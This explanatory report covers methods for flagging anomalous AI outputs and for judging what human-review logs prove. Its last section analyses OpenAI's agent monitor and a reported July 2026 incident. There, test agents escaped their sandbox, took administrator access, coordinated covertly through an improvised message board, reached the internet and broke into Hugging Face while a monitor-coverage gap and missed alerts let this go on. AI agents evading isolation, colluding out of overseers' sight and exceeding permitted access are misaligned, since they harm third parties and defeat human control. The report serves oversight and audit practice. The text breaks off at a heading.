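# Detecting anomalous outputs of deployed AI systems and verifying that human review took place

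## Exception reports, review logs and what counts as human review

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise documents, decide applications or write software usually have people check some of the results, an arrangement commonly called human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and its output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Checking every output would often cancel the savings from using the system, so software picks out the unusual ones, a person looks at those, and a database keeps a record. Managers, regulators and courts may later treat that record as proof that a person was involved. How much it proves depends on what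 it contains and how easily someone could produce it without doing the check.

### From an output to an audit

Suppose an insurer uses a language model to condense each claim file into one page for the staff who decide on payment. One sixty-page file concerns water damage worth $18,400. The model's summary reads well, but it wrongly says that a pipe burst suddenly. A plumber's report on page 41 describes a leak that had gone on for months, and the policy covers only sudden damage.

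The insurer's software checks each new summary before anyone uses it. An output that falls outside set limits, or looks unlike the rest, is an exception. Methods of finding exceptions vary; this insurer's rule is that every claim above $15,000 gets a check. The software may send an exception on its own to a person or team for a response, which makes it an alert, or list it with the day's other exceptions in an exception report, and in both cases the summary joins a queue.

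The quality of flagging is measured by recall, the share of all bad outputs that the method catches, and precision, the share of flagged outputs that are bad. If the model writes 1,000 summaries in a day, 50 of them bad, and the software flags 80, of which 20 are bad, recall is 40 percent and precision is 25 percent. The other 30 bad summaries go straight to the claims staff without review, however careful the reviewers are. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a small study of AI assurance in public services, similarly concludes from its own routing results that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, so appointing competent people is not enough.

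A reviewer, J. Marsh, opens the water-damage summary. She can approve it, correct it, reject it or pass it to someone more senior. The approval rate is the share of reviewed items that reviewers let through, and anyone can compute it from the records. The catch rate is the share of faulty items that a reviewer stops. It is much harder to obtain because somebody has to know which items were faulty. Some organisations therefore add items with known faults, called planted errors, to the queue.

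Software then writes Marsh's decision to the review log, which records who checked which output, when, what they saw and what they decided. Months later an auditor draws a sample of entries and asks whether the checks took place. By then Marsh has probably forgotten the claim, and the log entry is most of the evidence the auditor has.

### What a review log should hold

Companies use a review record format documented by Amazon Web Services (AWS) for A2I, a service that routes AI outputs to human reviewers and is now closed to new customers. According to AWS's *Amazon A2I Output Data*, the service's built-in tasks store the AI system's full response, the conditions that triggered the review, and the reviewer's answer. The records can also include an identifier for the reviewer, the times the reviewer accepted and submitted the task, and the seconds of active work. In one sample entry, the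 reviewer accepted the task at 18:59:15 and submitted it at 18:59:58, with 40.5 seconds of active work.

In this format, the stored response may include metadata that reviewers never saw, so an auditor cannot treat it as a copy of their screen. For one type of image-moderation task, the answer field records only positive answers, so it omits a reviewer's selection of "No content".

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running AI agents (programs that carry out a task through a series of actions), treats a human decision as evidence in its own right. Its list of what to record includes the approver's authority, the information presented and any modifications. Records may also need to cover what happened after the decision. In the opinion piece *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back*, Hopkins, a practitioner in the UK public sector, describes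 a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented authorities in an AI-generated draft and prepared a corrected version. The uncorrected draft still reached the court, and a log that ended with the lawyer's correction would not have shown this.

Put together, a useful entry for the water-damage claim might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
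| Output and model version | Full text of summary 7731; model version 4.2 | Which text the reviewer judged and which system wrote it |
| Reason for the flag | Claim above $15,000 | Whether the flagging rule worked as set |
| What the reviewer saw | Summary and all sixty pages of the file | Whether the error was visible |
| Identity and authority | J. Marsh; may reject or correct | Who responded, and with what power |
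| Opening and closing times | 14:21:08 and 14:32:40; nine minutes active | Whether there was time to read |
| Decision | Corrected | What the reviewer wanted to happen |
| Reason | "Plumber, p. 41: slow leak over months, no burst" | Whether the reviewer used the evidence |
| What the insurer finally used | Corrected text, sent to claims staff at 14:35 | Whether the decision took effect |

Many organisations ask for less. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) calls for a log of the reviewer and the content reviewed "if deemed appropriate", and makes auditing that log optional too. For many cases it accepts an existing step, such as signing off a document or closing a ticket. That seems defensible for an internal memo, where a separate log could take more effort than the errors it caught would justify, and Oregon does ask for more detailed review requirements in higher-risk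 uses. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that under the European Union's AI Act, even the legal duty to keep logs is separate from the duty to oversee.

### Four claims and one log entry

A minimal log would hold something like "Summary 7731, approved, J. Marsh, 12 May 2026, 14:32". People may cite such an entry in support of four different claims:

- a named person responded;
- the person examined the output;
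- the person was able to notice an error;
- the person's decision could change the result.

Several different events could have produced an identical entry. Marsh may have compared the summary with the file for ten minutes and missed page 41, or approved eighty items in a row without opening any. She may have read carefully, but on a screen that had failed to load the plumber's report. Or the payment may have gone out at noon, two and a half hours before she pressed the button.

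Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, states the general rule that a yes-or-no question about an event can be answered from a record only if some procedure can recover the correct answer from the record's content. No procedure can recover from this entry whether the reviewer examined the result, was able to notice an error or had the power to change the result. The name and timestamp are evidence only that Marsh responded, assuming nobody else uses Marsh's login. Protecting the log against tampering does not help, because it preserves the entry without adding to it. Janssen is a single practitioner arguing from constructed cases, and his report sets out a test with expert panels but gives no results. Still, his reasoning is hard to dispute for an entry that contains so little.

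Timing gives some evidence of whether a reviewer examined the material. A forty-second review would refute a claim that someone had read sixty pages, but a long one proves less, because the reviewer may simply have left the window open. Written reasons are better evidence, and Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend that high-stakes systems require a justification in the reviewer's own words. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) presents a document evaluation tool that requires reviewers to complete their own evaluation before it shows them the AI's, and then displays the two side by side. This prevents reviewers from copying the AI's answer, though their own evaluations may still be careless.

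Someone can examine an output in good faith and still be unable to notice the error. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), five language models judged, sentence by sentence, summaries that human annotators had labelled faithful to the source. Across four collections, between 2 and 40 percent of these summaries contained at least one sentence that all five models flagged. The researchers checked 78 of the flagged sentences by hand and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. Because the models had picked out those sentences as suspicious, the result doesn't give a general error rate for human readers, but it does show that people can pass a whole summary that, like Marsh's, contains a false sentence.

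Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and overlook evidence against it. In its review of earlier research, *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that people are especially prone to skip independent checks of automated advice when their mental load is high. A reviewer with a long queue is likely to have a high mental load.

Reviewers may also need evidence from outside the document to notice an error. Hopkins describes a case in which AI-generated court transcripts carried a real transcriber's name and signature, although she had neither made nor certified them. Opposing counsel obtained an independent transcript, compared it with the original and found 39 discrepancies, some of which could not have been found by checking the original alone.

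*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the use of AI to build and test software, gives an indicator for each condition for competent review. It measures competence by the reviewer's unaided catch rate on planted errors, time by comparing the median review time with the time available, and information by searching the decision records for missing fields. It also states as a rule that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. In the insurer's case, a reviewer who approved all 80 flagged summaries would have a 100 percent approval rate and a catch rate of zero. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean desirable oversight either, and asks for qualitative reviews of cases alongside the figures.

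To show that a reviewer could change the result, Janssen asks for evidence that they had the authority and enough time to intervene at the point of decision. A "rejected" entry in the log is not enough, because the review may have been only advisory. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes advisory reviews in which a person can record a rejection but the software can still carry out the action. The author had built an approval queue to reserve some decisions for humans, and reports that it failed the book's own audit of such controls.

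### Formal and substantive review

A formal review is a check that leaves the required record, whether or not anyone examined the output. In a substantive review, a person examines the output against evidence and can change the result. A poor log may show the same entry for both, and an organisation may sincerely believe its reviews are substantive when they are only formal. The gap can originate in the policy itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2022 comparison by Green of 41 government oversight policies with research on how people use computers, which concluded that people generally could not perform the functions those policies gave them.

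Financial auditors face the same problem when they test managers' reviews of accounts. *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates company auditors in the United States, warns that a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review is effective. Auditors should instead look at the steps the reviewer took to investigate differences, the conclusions reached, and the reviewer's competence and authority. In the alert's worked example, the auditor obtains the information that a branch controller used, repeats the analysis and compares the results. For the insurer, this would mean taking a sample of Marsh's approvals and repeating the comparison against the full claim files.

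The PCAOB also bars auditors from inferring that a control works merely because tests of the accounts found no errors. When a reviewer relies on a computer-generated report, the auditor must test whether that report is complete and accurate. An exception report is one such report. This work takes time and skill, which is presumably why counting signatures remains so attractive.

### The state of monitoring, and the problem of cheap records

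Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops from April and May 2025. They put attendance at over 250, although their separate head counts add up to 216. They sorted the material into six categories of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Overall, they found that practitioners agree that monitoring is needed, but that best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology are at an early stage.

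Several of the specific complaints concern steps that the water-damage summary went through. Participants wanted agreed baselines and thresholds for triggering a review, and they lacked reliable reference data for judging outputs. One found it unclear what the plan was after a system detected an anomaly. Others had trouble keeping logs across systems spread over many machines. Another asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring, given the number of compliance failures. The workshop statements come from discussion notes, so they are good evidence of what practitioners worry about but weak evidence of how often monitoring fails.

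Rao and colleagues list scaling human checks as a separate barrier. Reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of the systems, they add cost, and qualified people are hard to hire. At the insurer, reviewing eighty flagged summaries a day at ten minutes each takes a little over thirteen hours, or roughly two people's working day. If the insurer grows to 10,000 summaries a day and flags the same share, it will need about eighteen reviewers. If it keeps two, they will have about a minute for each flagged summary. The minimal log would still have 800 complete entries a day, even though each review had shrunk from ten minutes to about one.

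Workshop participants also raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people are judged by it. While nobody counts Marsh's entries, an entry is a fair sign that she did a review, because she has little other reason to make one. Once her manager counts them, or a regulator expects one for every flagged claim, she has a reason to make entries whether or not she does the reviews. Since an approval takes only a click, an entry is then no longer evidence of a review. A written reason that cites page 41 should remain useful evidence for longer, because it is harder to produce without opening the file, though a language model can now supply plausible reasons too. How much value records lose in practice, and which kinds hold up better, are empirical questions, and Gaube and colleagues caution that even the conditions for effective human oversight of AI are not yet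 understood.

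## How unusual outputs are flagged

The insurer's rule of checking every claim above $15,000 is the simplest of five common ways to choose outputs for review. An organisation can also track the daily rate of flags on a control chart, measure how far a new output lies from past ones, ask the model the same question several times, or have a second model grade the result. Each method compares the output with something different, so each misses different errors. Organisations have little guidance on which method to choose. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who said it was often unclear what to monitor and how.

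### Fixed rules and control charts

A fixed rule is a condition that someone writes in advance and software tests on every output. Besides checking the size of the claim, the insurer might flag a summary that gives no date of loss, runs to fewer than 100 words, or contains a dollar amount that appears nowhere in the file. To check the dollar amounts, software extracts them from the summary, searches the file for each one, and flags the summary if any are missing. Such rules take little computing power, and a reviewer can see at once why an output is in the queue.

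However, rules flag only the problems their author thought of. The water-damage summary reached Marsh because the claim was for $18,400. In a $9,000 claim, the same false sentence about a burst pipe would have gone straight to the claims staff, because it has no amount or date for a rule to check and leaves no field blank.

A control chart tracks the flag rate over time. Factories have long used such charts to separate ordinary variation on a production line from a real change. Suppose the insurer now produces 2,000 summaries a day and its rules normally flag 1 percent of them, or 20. The daily count will vary by chance even if nothing has changed. With p as the normal rate and n as the number of outputs in a day, the chart's limits are

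p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n).

The square root is the standard deviation of the daily rate, here about 0.22 percentage points, so the limits are about 0.33 and 1.67 percent. Software therefore raises an alarm on any day with 34 or more flags, or six or fewer. Chance alone would cause an alarm about once a year.

Such wide limits make the chart slow to detect small changes. If a new version of the model raised the flag rate from 1 to 1.3 percent, the count would cross the upper limit on only about 7 percent of days, and the insurer would wait two weeks on average for the first alarm. The period used to calculate p is also the chart's baseline, so if the model already misread plumbers' reports during that period and still does so at the same rate, the chart shows no change. An alarm shows only that something changed that day, and staff still have to find the cause.

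Ideally the insurer would chart errors instead of flags, but without reliable reference data it rarely knows how many errors occurred. Rao and colleagues list drift, a gradual change in a system's data or performance, among the things practitioners find hard to detect.

### Distance from past outputs

An embedding model turns a text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which acts as a position in a space where texts with similar wording and subject lie close together. The insurer first computes the positions of, say, 10,000 past summaries that its staff accepted. For each new summary, software computes the position, measures the distance to the third-nearest past summary, and flags the new one if that distance is greater than the same measurement for 99 percent of the past summaries. A page of repeated words, or a car accident filed under water damage, would probably land far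 from the rest, so the software can flag such faults even if nobody thought of them in advance.

In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) combined 33 types of embedding with ten general detection methods and tested them on existing collections of news, reviews, messages and abstracts. In each test, one kind of text counted as normal and another as anomalous. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous text gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100 percent, and random guessing gives 50 percent.

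The best embeddings averaged about 92 percent across the detection methods when news reports about earnings and takeovers were the normal texts and all other news was anomalous. Every embedding averaged between 44 and 56 percent when favourable IMDB film reviews were normal and unfavourable ones were anomalous. The two kinds of review discuss the same subjects in much the same vocabulary and differ only in their verdict. Anomalies on a different subject can also be hard to detect. No embedding averaged above 68 percent when psychology abstracts were normal and abstracts from other sciences were anomalous. None of these tests used AI outputs, so the scores cannot predict how the method would perform for the insurer, but they show the sort of difference it detects. *TAD-Bench* (2025) reports a similar contrast between spam messages, which formed compact clusters of their own in the embedding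 space, and hateful and offensive texts, which were scattered among the normal ones.

The way developers train embedding models explains much of this. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) describes how training places texts close together when their words appear in similar contexts, whether or not the texts are true. "Sydney" and "Canberra" should therefore lie about equally close to a question about Australia's capital. To test the argument, Marín had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory, which produced wrong answers in natural wording, and checked whether each wrong answer lay further from the question than the right one did. On subjects where wrong answers tended to include vocabulary foreign to the subject, the wrong answer lay further away in 88 percent of pairs. On subjects where answers follow a template, such as programming syntax, the figure was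 57 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent.

One person wrote all the wrong answers, and the paper is a single-author preprint, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the explanation fits the film reviews well, and it is a problem for the insurer because claims summaries follow a template, and replacing "slow leak" with "sudden burst" changes two words in one slot.

The insurer could instead measure the distance between the summary and the claim file. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tried this on several collections of hallucinations, which are statements that are false or that the source does not support. The detector combined embedding similarity with two other measures of how well a response matched its source. On 300 outputs of several language models, a threshold that caught about 95 percent of the hallucinated outputs also flagged 88 percent of the good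 ones. When Sinha made artificial errors by swapping in answers to other questions, the same method caught about 96 percent of them and flagged no good answers.

Sinha reports an even worse result on a collection called HaluEval, where every good answer was flagged. That result is harder to interpret because, as Marín points out, ChatGPT was instructed to write HaluEval's false answers, and his simple measure of an answer's distance from the question separated good answers from bad ones with an AUROC of 94 percent. The 300 outputs are better evidence because nobody asked the models for errors.

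### Disagreement among repeated answers

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If the file settles a point clearly, the answers should mostly agree, and wide variation suggests a guess. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps of the best-known measure, semantic entropy. For the water-damage claim, software could ask the model ten times what caused the damage. A smaller model then takes the answers in pairs and tests whether each implies the other. If both do, they go into the same group, so "a pipe burst" and "the pipe ruptured" count as one answer. With p as the share of answers in each group, the score is

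H = −Σ p ln p.

Suppose seven of the ten answers give a burst pipe as the cause, two a slow leak and one a storm. Then H is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.80. H ranges from 0 when all ten answers agree to 2.30 when all ten differ. The insurer might flag any summary whose H exceeds 0.5.

Marsh can tell from a score of 0.80 that the cause of the damage needs checking, but not which answer is right. Here the majority answer is wrong. If the model misreads page 41 the same way all ten times, the score is 0 and the summary passes.

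In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) put each question to a model in 30 paraphrases, with varying instructions and settings, and separated the confident errors that some variant corrected from the persistent ones that none did. When they re-evaluated 14 published methods of detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models, the persistent errors were the hardest to detect and to correct. The detectors also gave higher scores to answers in which the model expressed doubt than to confident wrong ones. The insurer needs the opposite, because a summary that calls the cause unclear already warns its reader.

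Summaries are also a poor fit for the method. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors across 17 datasets, with five repeated answers per question where a method needed them. On news summaries by four open models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 52 to 56 percent. One likely reason is that two accurate summaries of the same article can include different facts, which software that groups whole summaries by meaning counts as disagreement. A related method, SelfCheckGPT, tests whether the repeated versions support or contradict the original summary, and it reached 59 to 70 percent when it used an entailment model for this test. The four models were small, so larger ones might give different results, and the labels of right and wrong came from another language model. Asking about one fact at a time, as in the example, should avoid some of these problems, but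 someone must then choose the facts.

Errors in a long text can also make later errors look more certain. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) compared the first false claim in each run with the false claims that directly followed it. The later claims were nearly four times as numerous, and their semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower in four small models. A plausible explanation is that each new sentence has to fit what the model has already written. Once the model has written that the pipe burst suddenly, a sentence saying the owner responded promptly follows easily and comes out much the same each time. This is also a single-author preprint, and the largest model in this test had only eight billion parameters.

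Methods that generate repeated answers also consistently cost more than those that use a single output, according to Li and colleagues' comparison on one model. For the insurer, ten answers could mean processing a sixty-page file ten times.

### A second model as grader

A second language model can read the summary and the file and judge whether the file supports the summary. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), researchers gave this task to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, asking each for a verdict, a short reason and the exact words in the summary that the source did not support. For the water-damage claim, a good grader would return the phrase about the sudden burst and cite page 41. Marsh could then check one sentence against one page. OpenAI also uses a language model to monitor its own AI agents.

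This method has the best chance of catching Marsh's error because it compares the content of the summary with the evidence. In Sinha's test on HaluEval, GPT-4o-mini flagged 67 percent of the hallucinated answers and 7 percent of the good ones. If the embedding-based detector's threshold were made strict enough that it also caught only 67 percent of the hallucinated answers, it would still have flagged an estimated 78 percent of the good ones. The hand check in *Averaging Bias* is also encouraging, since it confirmed most of the sentences that all five models had flagged.

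Other evaluations are much less favourable. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) tested graders on mental health chatbots' responses. The GPT models missed 90.7 percent of the hallucinations in the researchers' own dataset and 98.4 percent in another. OpenAI's o3 caught every omission, but more than four in five of its omission flags were wrong. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested six models on real conversations and judged them unreliable at detecting hallucinations without examples or further training. The weakest caught 28 percent. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a model's grades for answers to a Polish legal exam differed substantially from the human examiners' grades.

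Graders seem to do better when the source contains the answer and the question is narrow, and worse when the standard is a matter of professional judgment. If so, it is sensible to ask a grader whether the file supports a particular sentence, but not whether the summary is good. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better than the graders in these studies, which are older or smaller, but the insurer would have to measure that on its own claims. It would also need to watch for errors that the grader shares with the model it checks, particularly if both come from the same developer.

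A grader that looks only for unsupported statements will miss omissions. The instructions in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* define a hallucination as information that the article does not support, so leaving the plumber's report out of a summary would not count as one. Omissions may be the bigger problem in long files. *Gavel* (2026) used checklists to evaluate 12 models' summaries of legal cases and found that the models left things out more often than they invented them. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered about 64 percent of the expected items for cases of around 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but only 48 percent for those of around 512,000. The insurer could give its grader a similar checklist, with the cause of damage, its duration and any policy exclusion, and have it look for each item in both the file and the summary.

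### Why most flags are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false flags when bad outputs are rare. Suppose the insurer has produced 100,000 summaries, of which 100 are bad. Its detector catches 90 percent of the bad summaries and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones. Both rates together are far better than most of the results above.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
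| Bad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,089 flagged summaries, 90 are bad, a precision of about 8 percent. Reviewing them all would take about 36 hours at two minutes each, or about 180 hours at the ten minutes a sixty-page file might need. Because so few are bad, Marsh would be right to approve most of the queue, and no one could tell from her approval rate whether she had looked.

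At the rates Sinha found for GPT-4o-mini, the same 100,000 summaries would produce 67 true flags and 6,993 false ones. Precision would fall to about 1 percent, and reviewing the flags at two minutes each would take 235 hours. Rates from one collection of questions and answers may not hold for insurance claims, but a false-flag rate that looks low in a research paper can still produce more flags than a review team can handle.

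Overall accuracy, the share of all outputs that a detector classifies correctly, can be high even when the detector misses every anomalous output. A detector that flagged nothing would be 99.9 percent accurate on the insurer's summaries. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* reports an accuracy of 86 to 90 percent for a method called SAC3, which had classified every response as free of hallucinations.

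The insurer can raise precision by applying the detector where errors are more common. If 1 percent of the summaries of water-damage claims were bad, ten times the overall share, the same detector would have a precision of about 48 percent on them. Raising the threshold for a flag also shortens the queue, but it usually lowers recall, and the bad summaries that the detector misses don't appear in the queue.

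### Sampling the outputs that passed

The insurer can calculate precision from the flagged summaries alone, but not recall, because recall depends on how many bad summaries the detector missed. The queue contains 90 bad summaries, but there could be 100 in total or 1,000. To estimate the total, someone has to check a random sample of the unflagged summaries against the files.

Finding no bad outputs in a random sample of unflagged ones only puts an upper limit on the error rate. If a share p of the unflagged outputs is bad, the probability that n randomly chosen ones are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 1,000 good outputs, the insurer can say with 95 percent confidence only that the error rate is below about 0.3 percent. That limit allows nearly 300 bad summaries among the 98,911 unflagged ones, while the true number in the example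 is ten.

A useless detector could pass the test. If it missed all 100 bad summaries, about one in 1,000 of the unflagged summaries would be bad, and a random sample of 1,000 would still contain no bad ones more than a third of the time. To show that the rate of bad summaries among those unflagged is below 0.01 percent, the insurer would need to review 30,000 of them and find none bad, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each.

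This assumes that the reviewers notice every bad summary in the sample. If they catch only half, 1,000 clean results could still mean an error rate as high as about 0.6 percent, instead of 0.3. Reviewers therefore need to check the sample more carefully than the daily queue, and it makes sense to give them more time to do so.

The insurer can find missed errors faster by also sampling where they are likely, for instance among summaries that scored just under the limit, much as banks test transactions just below an alert threshold. This sample will probably have a higher error rate than the rest, so the insurer can't use it alone to estimate the overall rate. It will also miss confident errors that scored well below the limit, such as a misreading that the model repeats ten times out of ten, which only the random sample can catch.

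### What a falling flag rate can mean

Managers are likely to welcome a drop in the number of flags. The number depends, however, on how many outputs are bad, what share of them the detector catches, and how many good outputs it flags by mistake. In the example of 100,000 summaries, two opposite changes have almost the same effect:

| | Bad summaries | Recall | Flags | Bad summaries missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
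| Before | 100 | 90% | 1,089 | 10 |
| Model makes half as many errors | 50 | 90% | about 1,045 | 5 |
| Detector catches half as many | 100 | 45% | 1,044 | 55 |

A control chart would not detect either change. For 100,000 outputs and a normal rate of 1.089 percent, its lower limit is about 990 flags, and both changes fall well inside the ordinary range. A detector that caught no bad summaries would still produce its 999 false flags and stay above the limit. The count could therefore fall below the limit only if there were fewer false flags. That could happen if someone raised the threshold to shorten the queue, or if the model's style moved closer to that of past summaries. A mild winter with fewer expensive claims would also reduce the flags from the $15,000 rule, even if the model and the rule stayed the same.

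A better model can also make the detector worse. Kim and colleagues argue that as models learn to express doubt, their remaining errors are mostly confident ones, which uncertainty-based methods are least able to detect. Sinha makes a similar argument about embeddings, that newer models' errors look more like correct text. His evidence is thin because it comes largely from comparing biographies by the older GPT-3 with ChatGPT's answers in HaluEval. Still, if the insurer replaced its model and saw fewer flags, the new model could be making fewer errors while the detector caught a smaller share of them.

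Counting the missed errors would distinguish the two cases in the table, but missed errors are rare even in the bad case. With 55 bad summaries among nearly 99,000 unflagged ones, the insurer would have to check about 5,400 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. It takes less work to keep a set of 100 summaries with known errors and run the detector on them after every change. If the detector used to flag 90 of them and now flags 45, its recall on errors of that kind has fallen.

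The result depends on which errors the set contains. Sinha's detector detected swapped-in answers almost perfectly but failed on errors that models had made on their own, so the insurer should fill the set with real mistakes from its own claims. A new version of the model may make different mistakes from the earlier versions that produced these, and the insurer can find them only by continuing to sample new summaries.

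## OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents and the alerts before the July 2026 breach

OpenAI uses a second language model to monitor the AI agents that write software for its own staff. After an agent's session, this model reads everything the agent saw, every command it ran, and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. It checks for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended, and rates how serious each case looks. Serious cases go to people within 30 minutes. When OpenAI described the system in March 2026, the monitoring model was GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the system had caught agents disguising commands and trying to upload files to the public internet, among other things.

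OpenAI said the system covered 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic. According to IT Brief UK, by then the monitor had run for five months and processed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 of them triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff had provoked bad behaviour as a test. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

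A thousand alerts in five months is six or seven a day, few enough for a small team to examine each one properly. But the number of alerts doesn't measure recall, the share of problematic sessions that the monitor flags, because the monitor can process a session and miss the problem in it.

### Agreement with employees' reports

OpenAI's main evidence on this point was that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported through internal channels, along with further cases that nobody had reported. This is a sensible minimum test, but it does not establish recall, because employees report only what they notice.

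Suppose 100 sessions contain misbehaviour, obvious in 20 and well hidden in 80. Employees report ten of the obvious cases. The monitor flags all 20 obvious cases and eight of the hidden ones. It has caught every case the employees reported and 18 they did not, but its recall is 28 percent.

The comparison would give a fair estimate of recall only if employees were as likely to report a hidden case as an obvious one. Even then, by the rule of three, catching every case in a set of 30 reports would be compatible with missing up to about 10 percent of all cases.

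The deliberate tests could provide better evidence because, like the insurer's set of summaries with known errors, they would let staff count what the monitor missed, including cases an ordinary user would overlook.

Also, employees can report only the sessions they take part in. When an agent works alone in a training run or an automated test, no user is present to notice odd behaviour.

### Tests outside the monitor's coverage

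The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026 were working alone in this way. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that they were taking part in internal tests of hacking ability and that the breach did not involve its public products. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells, but most of the damage came from a research model never intended for release. Both models ran without the usual safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their full abilities. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another, but they got out by exploiting weaknesses in a shared internal software service.

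OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the monitor described in March did not run on these tests. The 99.9 percent figure was a share of coding traffic, which did not include the hacking tests. In August OpenAI also described its earlier coverage more loosely, as "a significant majority" of internal coding use and many of its main training runs. This wording is consistent with the March figure but makes it harder to know what that figure meant.

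### The record of alerts

Without the monitor, OpenAI relied on ordinary security tools, an outage and staff noticing problems to warn it. Its technical report gives enough dates to reconstruct what happened to each warning.

| Date in 2026 | What came to notice | Who looked | What they did | What reached those in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board; forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI describes no decision | Incident-response leaders were still unaware of the board's existence in early July |
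| 27 June | Probing of the internal network | Security responders | On-call staff advised that the test run need not stop | OpenAI does not say |
| 5 July | An outage of the shared service | Incident responders | Took the service offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July | The break-in, but not the message board or its significance |
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI lists no alert | Nobody, as far as the timeline shows | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing from OpenAI's own systems |
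| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | Incident responders | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later | The link to Hugging Face, on 20 July |

The message board began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in the shared service asking others for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet. Around that date, more than six weeks before the breach, an internal team noticed both the message board and the internet access, the two main elements of the breach. OpenAI doesn't name the team or explain whom it told. It concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote "should have" in its blog post of the same day.

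The delay probably did harm beyond the lost time, because the research model kept training while its agents could use the board and reach the internet. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded agents for using improvised channels to work together, which probably made them more likely to think of doing the same during the July tests. Misbehaviour that goes unnoticed in training can make the model more likely to misbehave again, whereas a false summary that Marsh misses makes only one claim wrong.

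### An investigation that let the run continue

The alert of 27 June is the most instructive of the series because people investigated it. A security tool had detected a port sweep, a systematic search for services that respond on a network. Responders traced it to the hacking test and discovered that agents were using the shared service to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run was not required.

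This was far from a formal review, but the responders examined evidence and identified the right source, and a detailed log of their work would probably have satisfied an auditor. It is less clear whether they could have stopped the run themselves, since OpenAI describes their conclusion only as advice. The case also shows that a careful review can find the facts and still lead to a bad decision.

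OpenAI gives no reason for the advice, but the activity may have seemed normal for its setting. Agents whose task is to hack software will set off alarms designed to detect hackers, so a responder who traces the alarm to a hacking test may consider the matter settled. The responder would then know where the activity came from, but not whether the agents had gone beyond the systems they were allowed to attack.

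The investigation also seems to have missed that agents had gained administrator access to the shared service the day before. They used this access to run their own commands there until 4 July. OpenAI mentions evidence of it only in its account of the next investigation, on 5 July.

That investigation began because the agents' heavy traffic had knocked the service out late on 4 July. If they had used it less, there might have been no outage to investigate. The responders found an unauthorised administrator account and altered settings, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then blocked the weaknesses they knew of and reported the flaw to the software's maker.

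These measures were substantial, but they treated the problem mainly as faulty software. The leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board, although the internal team had seen it in May and the June responders had identified it again. The rebuild happened to erase the board, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

On 6 July the rebuilt service rejected three attempts to contact outside addresses. OpenAI's timeline includes the attempts but no alert about them, and OpenAI may have found them only when it reconstructed events afterwards. Blocked attempts are easy to overlook because the control appears to have worked, but these showed that agents were still trying to reach the internet. They succeeded just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, and had a new board by that afternoon.

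### How OpenAI learned of the breach

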